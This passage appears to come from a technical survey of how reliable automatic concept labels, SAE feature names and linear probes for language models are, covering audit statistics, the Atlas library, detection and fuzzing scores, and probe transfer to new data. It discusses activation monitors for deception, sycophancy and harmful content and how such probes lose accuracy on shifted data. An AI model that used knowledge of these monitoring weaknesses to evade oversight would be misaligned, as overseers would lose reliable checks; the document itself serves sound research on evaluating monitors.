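Here $\hat p$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of labels, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is 71% to 87%, so 100 labels are too few to tell a tool that is right 75% of the time from one that is right 85%. If the checker accepts 800 of 1,000 labels, the interval narrows to 77% to 82%.

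The formula applies only if each label is right or wrong independently of the others, but errors tend to cluster in certain texts. Suppose the 100 labels are the top five for each of 20 texts, and the correlation between errors in two labels on the same text is 0.3. The labels carry about as much information as $100/(1+4\times0.3)$, or 45, independent labels, and the range widens to 66–89%. Taking one label from each of 100 texts avoids the problem, but the checker has to read five times as many texts.

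A random sample also consists mostly of labels the tool prints often. In a library of 10,000 concepts, at least 9,900 will not appear among 100 sampled labels. An auditor who cares about rare concepts can sample common and rare labels separately, then weight each group's rate by its share of the printed labels to get the overall rate.

Comparing the tool's labels with existing annotations, instead of checking the labels directly, can understate its precision, because a missing annotation may mean only that nobody looked for the concept. Suppose 80 of 100 printed labels are correct, but the annotations record only 60% of the concepts that are present. Only 48 of the printed labels will have a match, so the tool's precision will appear to be 48%. Madsen and colleagues track precision against incomplete annotations of this kind to compare training runs, but not to measure absolute quality.

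People can look for concepts that the tool missed by reading the text and writing down what it contains before they see the tool's list. This is more efficient than checking randomly chosen concepts that the tool didn't list. If 20 concepts from a library of 33,000 are present in a text but missing from the list, a randomly chosen unlisted concept has about a 1 in 1,650 chance of being one of them, so a hundred such checks would probably find none.

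### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge can reject a correct label or accept a wrong one. Its sensitivity is the share of correct labels that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong labels that it rejects. If $\pi$ is the true precision, the share of labels that the judge accepts is

$$q = \text{sensitivity}\cdot\pi + (1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)$$

The first term counts correct labels that the judge accepts, and the second counts wrong labels that slip through. Solving for $\pi$ gives the correction:

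$$\pi = \frac{q + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For a judge with sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.70, an observed precision of 80% means a true precision of 0.50/0.65, or 77%.

Wrong labels may be harder to recognise in new data. In court judgments, for example, the tool might confuse branches of law that the judge checking the labels cannot tell apart. If the judge's specificity falls to 0.50 and the judge still accepts 80% of the labels, the tool's true precision is 0.30/0.45, or 67%. An auditor who applies the old specificity will still report 77% and miss the drop of ten percentage points.

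The correction also widens the range due to sampling, from 71% to 87% before correction to 63% to 87% at a specificity of 0.70 and 47% to 81% at 0.50. These ranges assume that the auditor knows the judge's error rates exactly, which is rarely true. A sample of 100 labels with a true precision of 77% contains only 23 wrong labels. If the judge rejects 16 of them, its estimated specificity is 0.70, with a Wilson interval of 0.49 to 0.84. That interval includes 0.50, which would lower the corrected precision to 67%.

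To get more wrong labels for measuring a judge's specificity, it is better to have people check more of the tool's own labels on the new data than to attach concept names to texts at random. A judge will find most random labels easier to reject than the tool's plausible mistakes, so using them will probably make the measured specificity too high.

### The Atlas library

Madsen and colleagues audited the Atlas library at each step of its construction. Their company built the library, so the audit was internal.

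In the first stage, an open language model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, attached 10 to 15 tags to each passage. The team preferred too many tags to too few, because later steps could merge duplicates but could not recover a concept the model had never tagged. The second stage turned the tags into named concepts. The same model rated 80,000 clusters of tags for coherence, and the team discarded about 17,000. After the team merged near-duplicates and added a few fixed lists for subjects such as tone, the library contained 33,732 concepts. In the third stage, the team trained the annotator on about 2.3 million passages and held back about 597,000 for testing.

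An LLM judge rated how relevant each label was to its passage, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Labels rated | Pairs of label and passage | Mean rating | Passages with an average of 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags from the first stage | 21.3 million | 3.62 | 99.9% |
| Concepts derived from those tags | 12.2 million | 3.50 | 99.7% |
| The annotator's labels on held-out passages | 4.93 million | 2.94 | 95.5% |

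Madsen and colleagues count any rating of 2 or higher as a success, a permissive standard that 97.5% of the individual tags and 98.0% of the concepts met. The annotator's 95.5% is the share of passages whose average rating reached 2, which is easier to achieve. A passage with five labels rated 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1 averages 2, even though three of its labels failed.

The annotator's mean rating of 2.94 is consistent with a wide range of failure rates. If every label received either a 1 or a 5, 51% of them would have failed. If the ratings were mostly 2s, 3s and 4s, almost none would have failed. The mean does limit how many labels could pass a stricter standard. With a pass mark of 4, no more than 65% could pass, because a larger share would push the mean above 2.94 even if all the other labels were rated 1.

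People also rated samples of 50 passages from the first two stages, and their ratings were about 0.4 points higher than the judge's. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the judge was, if anything, too strict. That conclusion is reasonable for the average rating, but the comparison does not measure the judge's specificity. With 10 to 15 tags per passage and a failure rate of 2.5%, a sample of 50 passages would contain only about 15 failed tags.

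The fall from 3.50 to 2.94 occurred even though the held-out passages came from the same sample as the training passages. Madsen and colleagues suggest that it may reflect training on positive labels alone and limits on how many labels the annotator could assign. The data changed more in the annotator's main use, which was labelling a corpus for the company's language model, Steerling-8B. The sample's web text came from a collection called DCLM, but about 84% of the corpus's tokens came from another collection, Nemotron-CC-HQ, which the judge's ratings do not cover. Nearly half of those tokens were from synthetic rewrites of web pages.

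### People's opinions of the Atlas names

Because an LLM judge may approve a fluent name for a meaningless cluster, Madsen and colleagues also tested whether people recognised the concepts. For each concept $c$, they listed the words $w$ with the highest lift, which is how much more common a word is in the concept's passages than in passages generally:

$$\text{lift}(w,c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

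Nine people looked at these lists for 100 concepts without seeing the Atlas names. They named the concepts themselves and rated whether the words formed a recognisable concept. Of their ratings, 55% were 4 or 5, 27% were 3, and 17% were 1 or 2.

Eight people then rated how well names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that people had written. Deliberately wrong names scored 2.08 when they belonged to concepts close in the library's subject classification and 2.72 when they belonged to concepts with similar embeddings.

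This is good evidence that the names are not arbitrary. But the comparison with human names favoured Atlas, because its language model had seen 50 to 100 of a cluster's tags while the people had seen only a list of words. The study also doesn't test whether the annotator assigns a concept to the right passages. If a third of the passages labelled "chronic illness" were about tired commuters, words such as "diagnosis" would still be far more common in that group than elsewhere, so they would top the list and people would approve of the name.

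### Concept detection in Steerling-8B

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B to predict text partly through the Atlas concepts. At each token, the model gives every concept a probability. To score concept detection, Madsen and colleagues first combine a concept's probabilities $k_{c,t}$ into the chance that it appears at least once in a passage:

$$k_c = 1 - \prod_t (1-k_{c,t})$$

The product covers only the tokens that the training procedure has hidden and that the model has to fill in. The team then compares $k_c$ with $y_c$, which is 1 if Atlas assigned the concept to the passage and 0 otherwise, and averages over all $n$ concepts:

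$$\text{concept loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n}\left[y_c\log k_c + (1-y_c)\log(1-k_c)\right]$$

A lower loss means closer agreement with the Atlas labels, including the wrong ones. The formula also treats every unassigned concept as absent. The validation passages were new to the model, but their labels came from the Atlas pipeline, so the validation does not independently check the labels. Madsen and colleagues also do not describe a test on a source that was absent from training.

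Steerling-8B has a concept loss of about 0.002, but nearly all the terms in that average come from concepts that Atlas did not assign. The annotator gave its held-out passages about eight labels each. If the validation passages have a similar number, a predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8/33,732 would also score about 0.002. The loss can still help compare versions of the model, but at this precision it is almost no use for judging how often the top concepts are right.

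For a separate measure called known concept alignment, a judge rates how well a concept's name fits the words that its vector most encourages the model to produce. Steerling-8B averaged 3.77 out of 5. The measure does not test whether the concept is present in any particular passage.

### Detection and fuzzing scores

In detection and fuzzing, two common tests of the names given to SAE features, a language model predicts a feature's activity from its name alone. Kim and colleagues adopted both tests from work by Paulo and colleagues.

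In the detection test, a language model called the scorer reads a feature's name and predicts, for each passage it is shown, whether the feature is active. For a hypothetical feature named "kidney dialysis", a program collects ten passages that activate the feature and ten random passages that don't, then shuffles them. If the scorer marks eight of the activating passages and one of the others as active, it is right about 80% of the first group and 90% of the second. The AUROC of its answers is the average of these two rates, 0.85, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

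Fuzzing tests a feature's label against individual words. The program marks some words in each passage, either those that activated the feature or others chosen at random, and the scorer decides whether the marked words fit the label. If the feature responds only to the word "machine" in passages about dialysis, the label may do well on detection but badly on fuzzing, because it identifies the right passages but not the right words.

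A broad name can easily score well when activating passages are compared with random ones. Suppose one passage in 20 is about health care, and the feature is active in one passage in 1,000. If someone renamed the feature "health care", a perfect scorer would accept all the activating passages and wrongly accept only 5% of the others, for a detection score of about 0.975. But the name would fit 50 passages for every one that activates the feature.

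The choice of activating passages also matters. Kim and colleagues took five passages from each quarter of the feature's activation range, to include weak activations as well as strong ones.

### How much the scores depend on the test

If a detection score measures something about a feature and its name, it should stay much the same when someone repeats the test with different examples. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested this on about 250 features at a time from SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one part of the procedure at a time and measured consistency with the intraclass correlation coefficient:

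$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The numerator is the variance between features. The denominator is that variance plus the variance within features, which is how much a single feature's score changes from one test to another. A value near 1 means features keep their relative scores, and van der Ben and colleagues call anything below 0.5 poor.

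| What changed | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus | Fuzzing, Pythia | Fuzzing, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Model that wrote the names | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Wording of the names | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Detection scores were fairly robust when a different model named the concepts or when the names were paraphrased, but not when the set of texts changed. Fuzzing scores were unreliable throughout, and even paraphrasing a name changed them a good deal.

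Average detection scores hid changes in how individual features ranked. For Pythia-160M, the mean score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections: the Pile (the mixture used to train the SAEs), general web text, Wikipedia and computer code. But when van der Ben and colleagues drew new examples from the same collection, the ten features with the best scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict (an average of 0.4 features, with 250 to choose from), or less. Someone who kept only the ten top-scoring features from one test would therefore have little reason to trust them more than the rest.

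Low consistency sometimes has a less worrying explanation. A feature for programming terms may rightly get a different score on computer code than on Wikipedia. Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge this, but also found poor consistency between the Pile and another collection of general web text, where specialised subjects are a less likely explanation. The ICC also falls when the features in a sample are all about equally well named, because there is little variance between them. The test may then still give a fair average, but it can't identify the most reliable names.

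The test setup affected scores more than the type of SAE did. The collection of texts accounted for 50% of the variance in detection scores on Apertus-8B, and the SAE type for 11%. A published claim that one type of SAE has better-named features may therefore depend on which texts its developers used. The study measures only consistency, so wrong names could score well even if the scores were perfectly repeatable.

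### Features that scores wrongly approve

To study what automatic scores miss, Kim and colleagues built DECODE, a system in which people examine the passages that activate a feature, the names three language models gave it, and each name's scores. Three interpretability researchers used it to sort the 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma-2-9B into five categories.

| Category | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
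|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The names fit the activating passages | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Noisy activation | The passages have no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Missed context | The names omit a shared topic or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Missed syntax | The names omit a shared surface pattern | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide a concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

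The three experts agree that about half the features have good names and that noisy features cause most of the failures. However, each expert assigned final categories by hand to only about 100 features, and a classifier extended those decisions to the rest. In the second of three steps, the system also automatically rejected features whose average scores fell below a default threshold, which Kim and colleagues had chosen partly to split the features roughly in half. This may help explain why all three experts ended up near 50%.

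To check the results, one of the system's developers used a language model to help assign a reference category to each of 233 features. The experts' decisions had a macro-F1 of 0.60 to 0.65 against this reference. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each category, weighted equally. The classifier's decisions scored only 0.23 to 0.29, but the features in the reference set were unusually difficult.

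A version of the system that used scores and fixed thresholds, without any human decisions, recognised only 10% of the noisy features and classified 58% of them as well explained. The experts recognised 67% to 87% in their sessions. A language model can evidently produce a name that passes these tests even when people find no common pattern in the activating passages.

In one case of incoherent splitting, a feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. Both labels were accurate, but a tool that reported only the first feature would miss "state", an arbitrary exception to the pattern. An expert found the problem by reading the two features' passages side by side.

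People also made mistakes, partly because of the order in which they saw the evidence. One expert read the automatic names before the passages and later had to reverse three decisions. In one case, the names included the word "missing", and the expert found few matching passages at first, then noticed paraphrases such as "citation omitted". The other two experts formed their own interpretations first and did not have this problem. This result supports hiding the label until the checker has read the text, but only weakly, because there were just three participants.

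### Training a model to write better names

In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to correct bad names by using the feature's activity as feedback. They trained a language model to propose several names for a feature, had a second model write texts to fit each name, and measured how strongly those texts activated the feature. They then trained the first model to prefer names whose texts activated the feature more strongly over plausible-sounding names whose texts activated it less, and repeated the process once.

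A reasonable name for a feature can be far from the pattern that activates it. Neuronpedia described one feature as concerned with coding syntax and web development, but a text written to fit that description did not activate it at all. SAEExplainer's name for the same feature mentioned the programming language Dart, and a text about Dart activated it strongly. GPT-5 described another feature as responding to third-person verbs ending in "-s", but the feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

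At one layer of Gemma-2-9B, texts written from Neuronpedia's default names activated the corresponding features 21% of the time. The rate was 39% for names written by GPT-5, 40% for those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 46% for those by SAEExplainer. The new names were also more distinctive. In a sample of 2,000 features from another model, unrelated features received similar names 3.7% of the time, compared with 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default names.

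Part of this advantage is expected, because He and colleagues trained the model on much the same kind of test as they used to evaluate it. The test also favours names that quote the exact words that trigger a feature. More importantly for a list of top concepts, the test starts from the name and checks whether matching texts activate the feature. A reader of the list already knows that the feature is active and needs to know whether its name fits the text. A feature that responds to both Dart and recipes would pass this test under the name "Dart", but the name would be wrong whenever the feature responded to a recipe.

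### Labels for images

Automatic image labels can also record a concept as absent when it was never checked. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a model that classifies images through scores for named concepts. A language model listed concepts for each class of image, and an automatic object detector then searched each training image only for the concepts listed under its class. If a photo in the class "beagle" also shows a bicycle, but "bicycle wheel" is listed only under another class, the training data will record the wheel as absent. A concept score trained on such data may partly reflect the image's class instead of the concept, and may then be wrong for street scenes in which dogs and bicycles appear together.

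Accurate classification does not show that the concept names are right either. Shi and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model of this general type can classify images accurately even if its concept scores are random mixtures of its internal features. With enough concepts, the final classifier can recover the information it needs from these mixtures. Their own design removes that classifier and compares an image's concept scores directly with those of a piece of text, but it still learns the concepts from automatic labels.

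A direct audit would have people check whether a name fits the highest-scoring images, and it should include random images for comparison. If the name "outdoor scene" fits 60 of the 100 highest-scoring images and 30 of 100 random ones, it is only twice as common among the top images, and the score may be responding to daylight. If "lighthouse" fitted 60 of the top images and none of the random ones, it would have the same precision but much stronger support.

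The same comparison works for text. An auditor can mix the labels a tool gave one text with labels it gave other texts, without telling the checker which are which. If the checker accepts 80% of the genuine labels and 5% of the borrowed ones, the labels are specific to their texts. If the checker instead accepts 50% of the borrowed labels, either the labels are general enough to fit almost any text or the checker is too lenient, and the 80% is much weaker evidence that the genuine labels fit.

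## Experiments that move probes to new data

An audit measures a tool's labels on one collection of texts. To learn how probes behave on other data, researchers run transfer experiments, in which they train a probe on one dataset and test it on another. Most of these experiments cover only a few concepts or average results over many, and they report AUROC or accuracy. There appears to be no study that tests a large concept library on new data and reports both AUROC and the precision of the top-ranked labels. It is therefore unknown how often the top five labels are correct on new data, even for probes with a published AUROC on that data.

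### Gaps in the published scores

The Atlas library would be large enough for such a study, but Madsen and colleagues rated its labels only on passages from the sample they had trained on. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to such a study in its choice of measures. It tests five probes for each of several behaviours, including deception and sycophancy, and reports the AUROC for each test set along with the share of positive texts that the probe catches at a 1% false positive rate.

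Even on held-out data of the original kind, a probe with a higher AUROC can catch a smaller share of the positive texts. One probe had an AUROC of 0.962 and caught 40% of them, while a probe of the same type for another behaviour had an AUROC of 0.928 and caught 60%. If 1% of texts contained the relevant behaviour, the probes' precisions would be about 29% and 38%. AUROC and the share caught both measure how well a probe ranks texts by one concept, so neither measures the accuracy of a list of top concepts for one text.

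Some entries give an AUROC of 1.000 and no second number because the test set contains fewer than 100 negative texts, so a 1% false-alarm rate would be less than one text. New data often come in small sets. Kantamneni and colleagues used shifted sets of 300 examples each. If half of those examples lack the concept, a single false alarm is a rate of 0.7%.

An average score can also hide concepts that probes fail to detect. *PoolBench* (2026) compared linear probes with small neural networks on three language models. Both kinds of probe scored almost perfectly on easy concepts, such as those marked by a writing style or a characteristic vocabulary, and near chance on hard ones, such as syntactic concepts. A library with 90 concepts at 0.99 and ten at 0.5 would average 0.94, but a tool using it would still print the names of the ten concepts its probes can't detect.

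The workshop abstract listed as *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* describes probes for "high-stakes" interactions, those that might lead to serious harm. The probes were trained on synthetic data and had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on varied real data. This is one of the more encouraging results on transfer, but the probes could still have scored poorly on some of the datasets.

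### SAE features against raw activations

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, using 113 datasets, each labelled with answers to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether a text message is spam, or whether one sentence follows from another. For each text, they took the last token's activation vector at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. They trained five standard types of classifier on these vectors, including logistic regression, which gives an ordinary linear probe.

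To build an SAE probe, they passed the same vector through an SAE and measured how much each feature's average value differed between the two groups of training texts:

$$d_i = \left|\,\bar{z}_i^{\,+} - \bar{z}_i^{\,-}\,\right|$$

Here $\bar{z}_i^{\,+}$ is feature $i$'s average over texts with the concept and $\bar{z}_i^{\,-}$ its average over texts without it. They kept the $k$ features with the largest differences, usually 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression to only those features. They hoped features resembling concepts would help in difficult conditions, where an ordinary probe might fit incidental patterns in the training data.

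With many SAEs to choose from, one of them will beat logistic regression on a given test set by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore picked the method with the highest AUROC on validation data and then recorded its AUROC on a separate test set. They did this once with the five ordinary methods and once with SAE probes added. With plenty of balanced training data, they selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Adding them also didn't improve the average score when training sets were small, from 2 to 1,024 examples, or when one class was much larger than the other.

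Choosing a probe by its validation score fails when the validation data do not resemble the test data. In an experiment with deliberately wrong training labels, Kantamneni and colleagues instead compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did no better. They made the same comparison on eight shifted test sets. Three were translations of texts from datasets about phrases such as "living room" and "social security", three were the altered sets about historical figures, and two were existing, deliberately extreme versions of tests of grammar and logical entailment.

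On average, logistic regression did better than the SAE probe on the shifted sets. This comparison used eight datasets, one SAE and one language model, so the evidence is thinner than the figure of 113 datasets suggests. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their other main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, but not this one. Anyone choosing a probe for new data has the same selection problem, because validation on the old data cannot show which probe will transfer.

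### An accurate name that failed in French

One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0 on validation data. On French translations of the sentences, its AUROC was 0.64. Kantamneni and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature was most active on the English phrase and completely inactive on the French. The feature's automatic name, "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", gave the right concept but left out the language, the kind of omission Karne warns about.

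An AUROC of 0.64 doesn't show whether the label could still be trusted when the feature fired. Suppose that 150 of the 300 French sentences mention a living room. If the feature fired on 42 of those and on nothing else, its AUROC would be 0.64 and every sentence it flagged would mention a living room. If it fired weakly on 54 of them and strongly on nine of the other sentences, its AUROC would also be 0.64, but the nine highest-scoring sentences would all be false positives.

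Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether they could use features' names to identify the ones that would fail. They chose three tasks on which SAE probes had transferred badly and took the eight features that best separated each task's training texts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the features, and OpenAI's o1 ranked the names by relevance to the task, after being told to put spurious ones lower. The team then trained probes on the top-ranked features, using between one and all eight. The table gives the features for the "living room" task, with shortened names.

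| Rank by name | Name | AUROC, English | AUROC, French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | living rooms or parlors | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 2 | locations and settings, particularly indoors | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| 3 | rooms or enclosed spaces | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 4 | locations within a house | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 5 | places, attractions and travel | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 6 | numbers, dates and measurements | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 7 | computer systems and engineering | 0.92 | 0.45 |
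| 8 | objects used in scientific experiments | 0.73 | 0.65 |

Pruning from eight features to one raised AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for entailment. For the third task, recognising politicians among historical figures, the paper's main text reports an increase of 0.077. This was presumably a decrease, because the next sentence says the task needs all eight features, and both the appendix and the figure's caption describe pruning as having failed on it. The two gains were small compared with the 0.36 that the main "living room" feature lost on translated text. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that the relevant features themselves did not generalise, and that spurious features were not the main reason for poor transfer.

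The features' names were also an unreliable guide to how well they would work in French. The feature ranked last by name, which was labelled as detecting objects used in experiments, had the highest AUROC in French. The ranking by name has a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with the French results for the first seven features, but only 0.17 for all eight. Ranking the features by their English AUROC gives only 0.21. Eight features are too few to measure either correlation precisely. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the names may need improving or that the French test set may have some quirk that the last feature detects.

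### The data used for labelling

Automatic names vary with the examples and with the model that writes them. One feature has two names in the results of Kantamneni and colleagues. Claude named it after places, attractions and travel in the "living room" experiment, while GPT-4o named it after events, activities and items in particular locations. The feature separated clickbait headlines from others with an AUROC of 0.97, but neither name suggests clickbait. Another feature identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.99 but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

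A probe can also score well on a dataset without detecting the concept named by the labels. A single feature had an AUROC of about 0.99 on each of three news-topic datasets, but Kantamneni and colleagues classed it as spurious because it tracked text length. A probe trained on one of these datasets and named after the topic might therefore detect length instead, and it would still pass tests on articles from the same source.

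They found a similar problem in a dataset of human and AI-generated text. The AI-generated texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human ones with a space. A feature that responded mainly to punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82. A logistic regression probe on raw activations had learned the same shortcut. When they ran that probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it was most active on punctuation. Testing a probe on unrelated text can show that it is misnamed without any new labelled data.

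Automatic labelling makes it easy to build thousands of concept vectors from one dataset. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) uses a vision-language model to label a set of images, then uses the labelled images to build a concept vector for each term in a long list that includes the 20,000 most common English words. The method then measures how sensitive the model under study is to a small change along each vector. Each vector depends on what else appears in the labelled images. If nearly every photograph with a ruler also showed a tumour, the "ruler" vector would partly encode tumours, and a different set of photographs would give a different vector with the same name.

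Writing new examples doesn't remove the dependence. Abdelwahab and colleagues varied their templates and contexts, but they generated all the examples with one language model and one prompt. They warn that the results may still follow a single distribution.

### Whether a question has an answer

The choice of dataset can also determine which SAE feature gets a concept's name. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied answerability, or whether a question can be answered from the information given. They searched Gemma 2 SAEs for single features that predicted answerability in 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions, and trained linear probes on the same examples. On other SQuAD examples, the best features were about 80% accurate and the linear probes about 90%.

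They then applied both to other kinds of question. One set contained short equations, some with a value for every variable and some with one variable left without a value. Another contained questions about the age of either a well-known actor or someone with an unfamiliar name. A third contained SQuAD-style questions, and a fourth contained yes-or-no questions about a passage.

Transfer was uneven for both methods. At layer 31, several features and the linear probe did well on the equations. A few features matched the linear probe on the SQuAD-style questions, and a few did well on the actors, where the linear probe did badly. The features did badly on the yes-or-no questions. Performance was generally worse at layer 20, including on the equations.

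When Heindrich and colleagues searched layer 20 using the yes-or-no questions, the equations or the actors, they found features that worked for each dataset and did better there than the features selected using SQuAD. Combining several features raised accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets. A library might therefore contain a suitable feature for a new domain even though the tool gives the label "unanswerable question" to a different one.

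Training on the yes-or-no questions instead tended to make transfer worse. Each unanswerable example in that dataset pairs a passage with a question from a similar example. Heindrich and colleagues note that this captures only one type of unanswerability. A probe trained on such pairs could learn to detect mismatches between passage and question, which would not help it recognize an undefined variable in an equation.

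### Asking the model about the concept

Asking the language model about a concept can also help a probe detect it. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) added a question to the end of each passage, such as whether it contained violence, and trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token of the combined text, a method they call prompted probing. They studied a version of GPT-4o and tested transfer on passages that experts had labelled by hand for harassment and violence.

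The experiments tested two concepts for transfer from English to other languages and between single messages and multi-turn conversations, giving four comparisons. Prompted probing transferred at least as well as an ordinary last-token probe in all four. SAE probes with max-pooling, which takes each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, often beat ordinary probes on data like the training data but transferred worse in two of the four comparisons.

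These comparisons match methods by their performance on the original data, so they measure how well that performance carries over, separately from how good it was initially. The full test set was modest, with 149 passages containing harassment and 222 containing violence before Tillman and Mossing divided it by language or format. AUROC was sometimes higher on the new data than on the original data because the new passages were easier.

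Prompted probing takes a lot of compute when the library of concepts is large. If the question comes after the passage, the model can process the passage once and reuse the result, but it still has to process a separate question for each concept. With 30-token questions, a library of 10,000 concepts would add 300,000 tokens of processing for every message. Using ordinary probes to produce a short list, and prompted probes to check only the top five concepts on it, would take far less compute.

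A prompted probe reads activations that the model produced after someone asked it about a specific concept, rather than while it processed the text without a question, as with an ordinary probe. A high score from a prompted probe may therefore be better evidence that the passage contains violence, but it is weaker evidence that the model was representing violence before the question appeared.

### Truth probes and medical questions

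Many early transfer experiments used truth probes, which are meant to separate true statements from false ones. *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a 2024 report, reran methods and datasets from three papers and discussed eight algorithms, some of which learned from true-or-false labels. It noted that such labels encourage a probe to predict what people would call correct, which may differ from what the model believes. If so, "truth" would be a slightly inaccurate name for what the probe detects, even before it is used on new data.

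Later studies disagreed about whether truth probes transfer. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) write that some studies reported a stable direction for truth, others reported that negation or paraphrasing broke it, and another found that probes transfer only between tasks that need similar skills. They argue that the disagreement is hard to settle because switching datasets changes the style, topic, wrong answers and difficulty all at once.

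To separate these changes, Mishra and colleagues took 500 questions from MedQA, a dataset based on the United States medical licensing exam. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote each question, once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one, in four styles: textbook prose, plain patient language, abbreviated clinical notes and casual internet writing. This gave 4,000 texts. The researchers trained probes on textbook versions of 400 questions and tested them on the remaining 100. The probes' AUROC on the textbook style averaged 0.775 across four language models.

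| What changed | Average fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.031 |
| Style of writing | 0.095 |
| Dataset, to MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Dataset, to MedMCQA | 0.21 |

They trained probes on questions from seven specialties and tested them on eight others. Performance fell only slightly on average, but AUROC ranged from 0.71 in rheumatology, where many conditions share symptoms such as fatigue and joint pain, to 0.86 in nephrology, which has a distinctive vocabulary.

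Clinical notes were the hardest style for all four models. Training on a mixture of styles recovered about 0.06 AUROC on the three styles other than textbook prose, so part of the loss came from gaps in the training data. Rewrites by a Gemini model also lowered AUROC, by an average of 0.079, so the result did not depend on Claude's way of writing. On 84 questions that members of the public posted online, the probes had AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.68 on the two larger language models, but only 0.61 and 0.54 on the two smaller ones.

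The table makes the difference between changing style and changing dataset look clearer than it is. Mishra and colleagues chose the best layer for each style using that style's test results, but kept the MedQA layer when they moved to another dataset. Under other rules for choosing the layer, the drop from changing style ranged from 0.080 to 0.160. A drop of 0.160 would be larger than the drop from moving to MMLU-medical, but still smaller than the drop from moving to MedMCQA.

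MedMCQA consists of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and AUROC on it was between 0.52 and 0.60, not far above chance. Mishra and colleagues rewrote 100 of its questions in MedQA's format without changing the answers. AUROC was 0.561 before the rewrite and 0.559 after it, so format was not the cause. The combined effects of style and specialty were also too small to explain the fall. They concluded, by elimination, that the cause was probably the way MedMCQA's question writers write wrong answers. If so, a probe named "medically incorrect" may partly track how one exam's question writers invent plausible mistakes.

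### Why the results differ

A fall in AUROC can mean that the probe's direction no longer fits, or that the new activations contain less information about the concept. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) raises this problem for models trained on a statistical prediction task. After a shift, the share of variance that a probe explained in one target quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, and the model's prediction error rose from within 3% of the best possible value to more than twice that value. The probe's raw scores alone could not show whether the model's representation had worsened or the new data carried less information about the target. The paper also warns that 0.40 may overstate the quality of the representation, because the target might be easier to predict directly from the model's inputs under the shift.

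A probe may fail on new data because the activations no longer carry the information, or because they carry it differently. Training a new probe on the new data can help distinguish these cases. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) did this with probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Probes still worked well when trained and tested on the same dataset, so the activations still carried the information. But the relation between activations and correctness differed between datasets, especially for long answers. Probes separated right from wrong answers less well on datasets left out of training, and largely lost that ability when trained on a different kind of task. More varied training data or a few labelled examples from the new domain might repair such a probe, but neither would help if the activations no longer carried the information.

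Pooling accounts for some of the disagreement about SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues mostly used the last token, which can miss a concept mentioned much earlier, while Tillman and Mossing let SAE probes draw on every token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried max-pooling on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes beat the ordinary methods rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary methods were still limited to the last token. The team then gave them a probe that learns how much attention to pay to each token:

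$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(h_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{h_t\cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{h_s\cdot q}}$$

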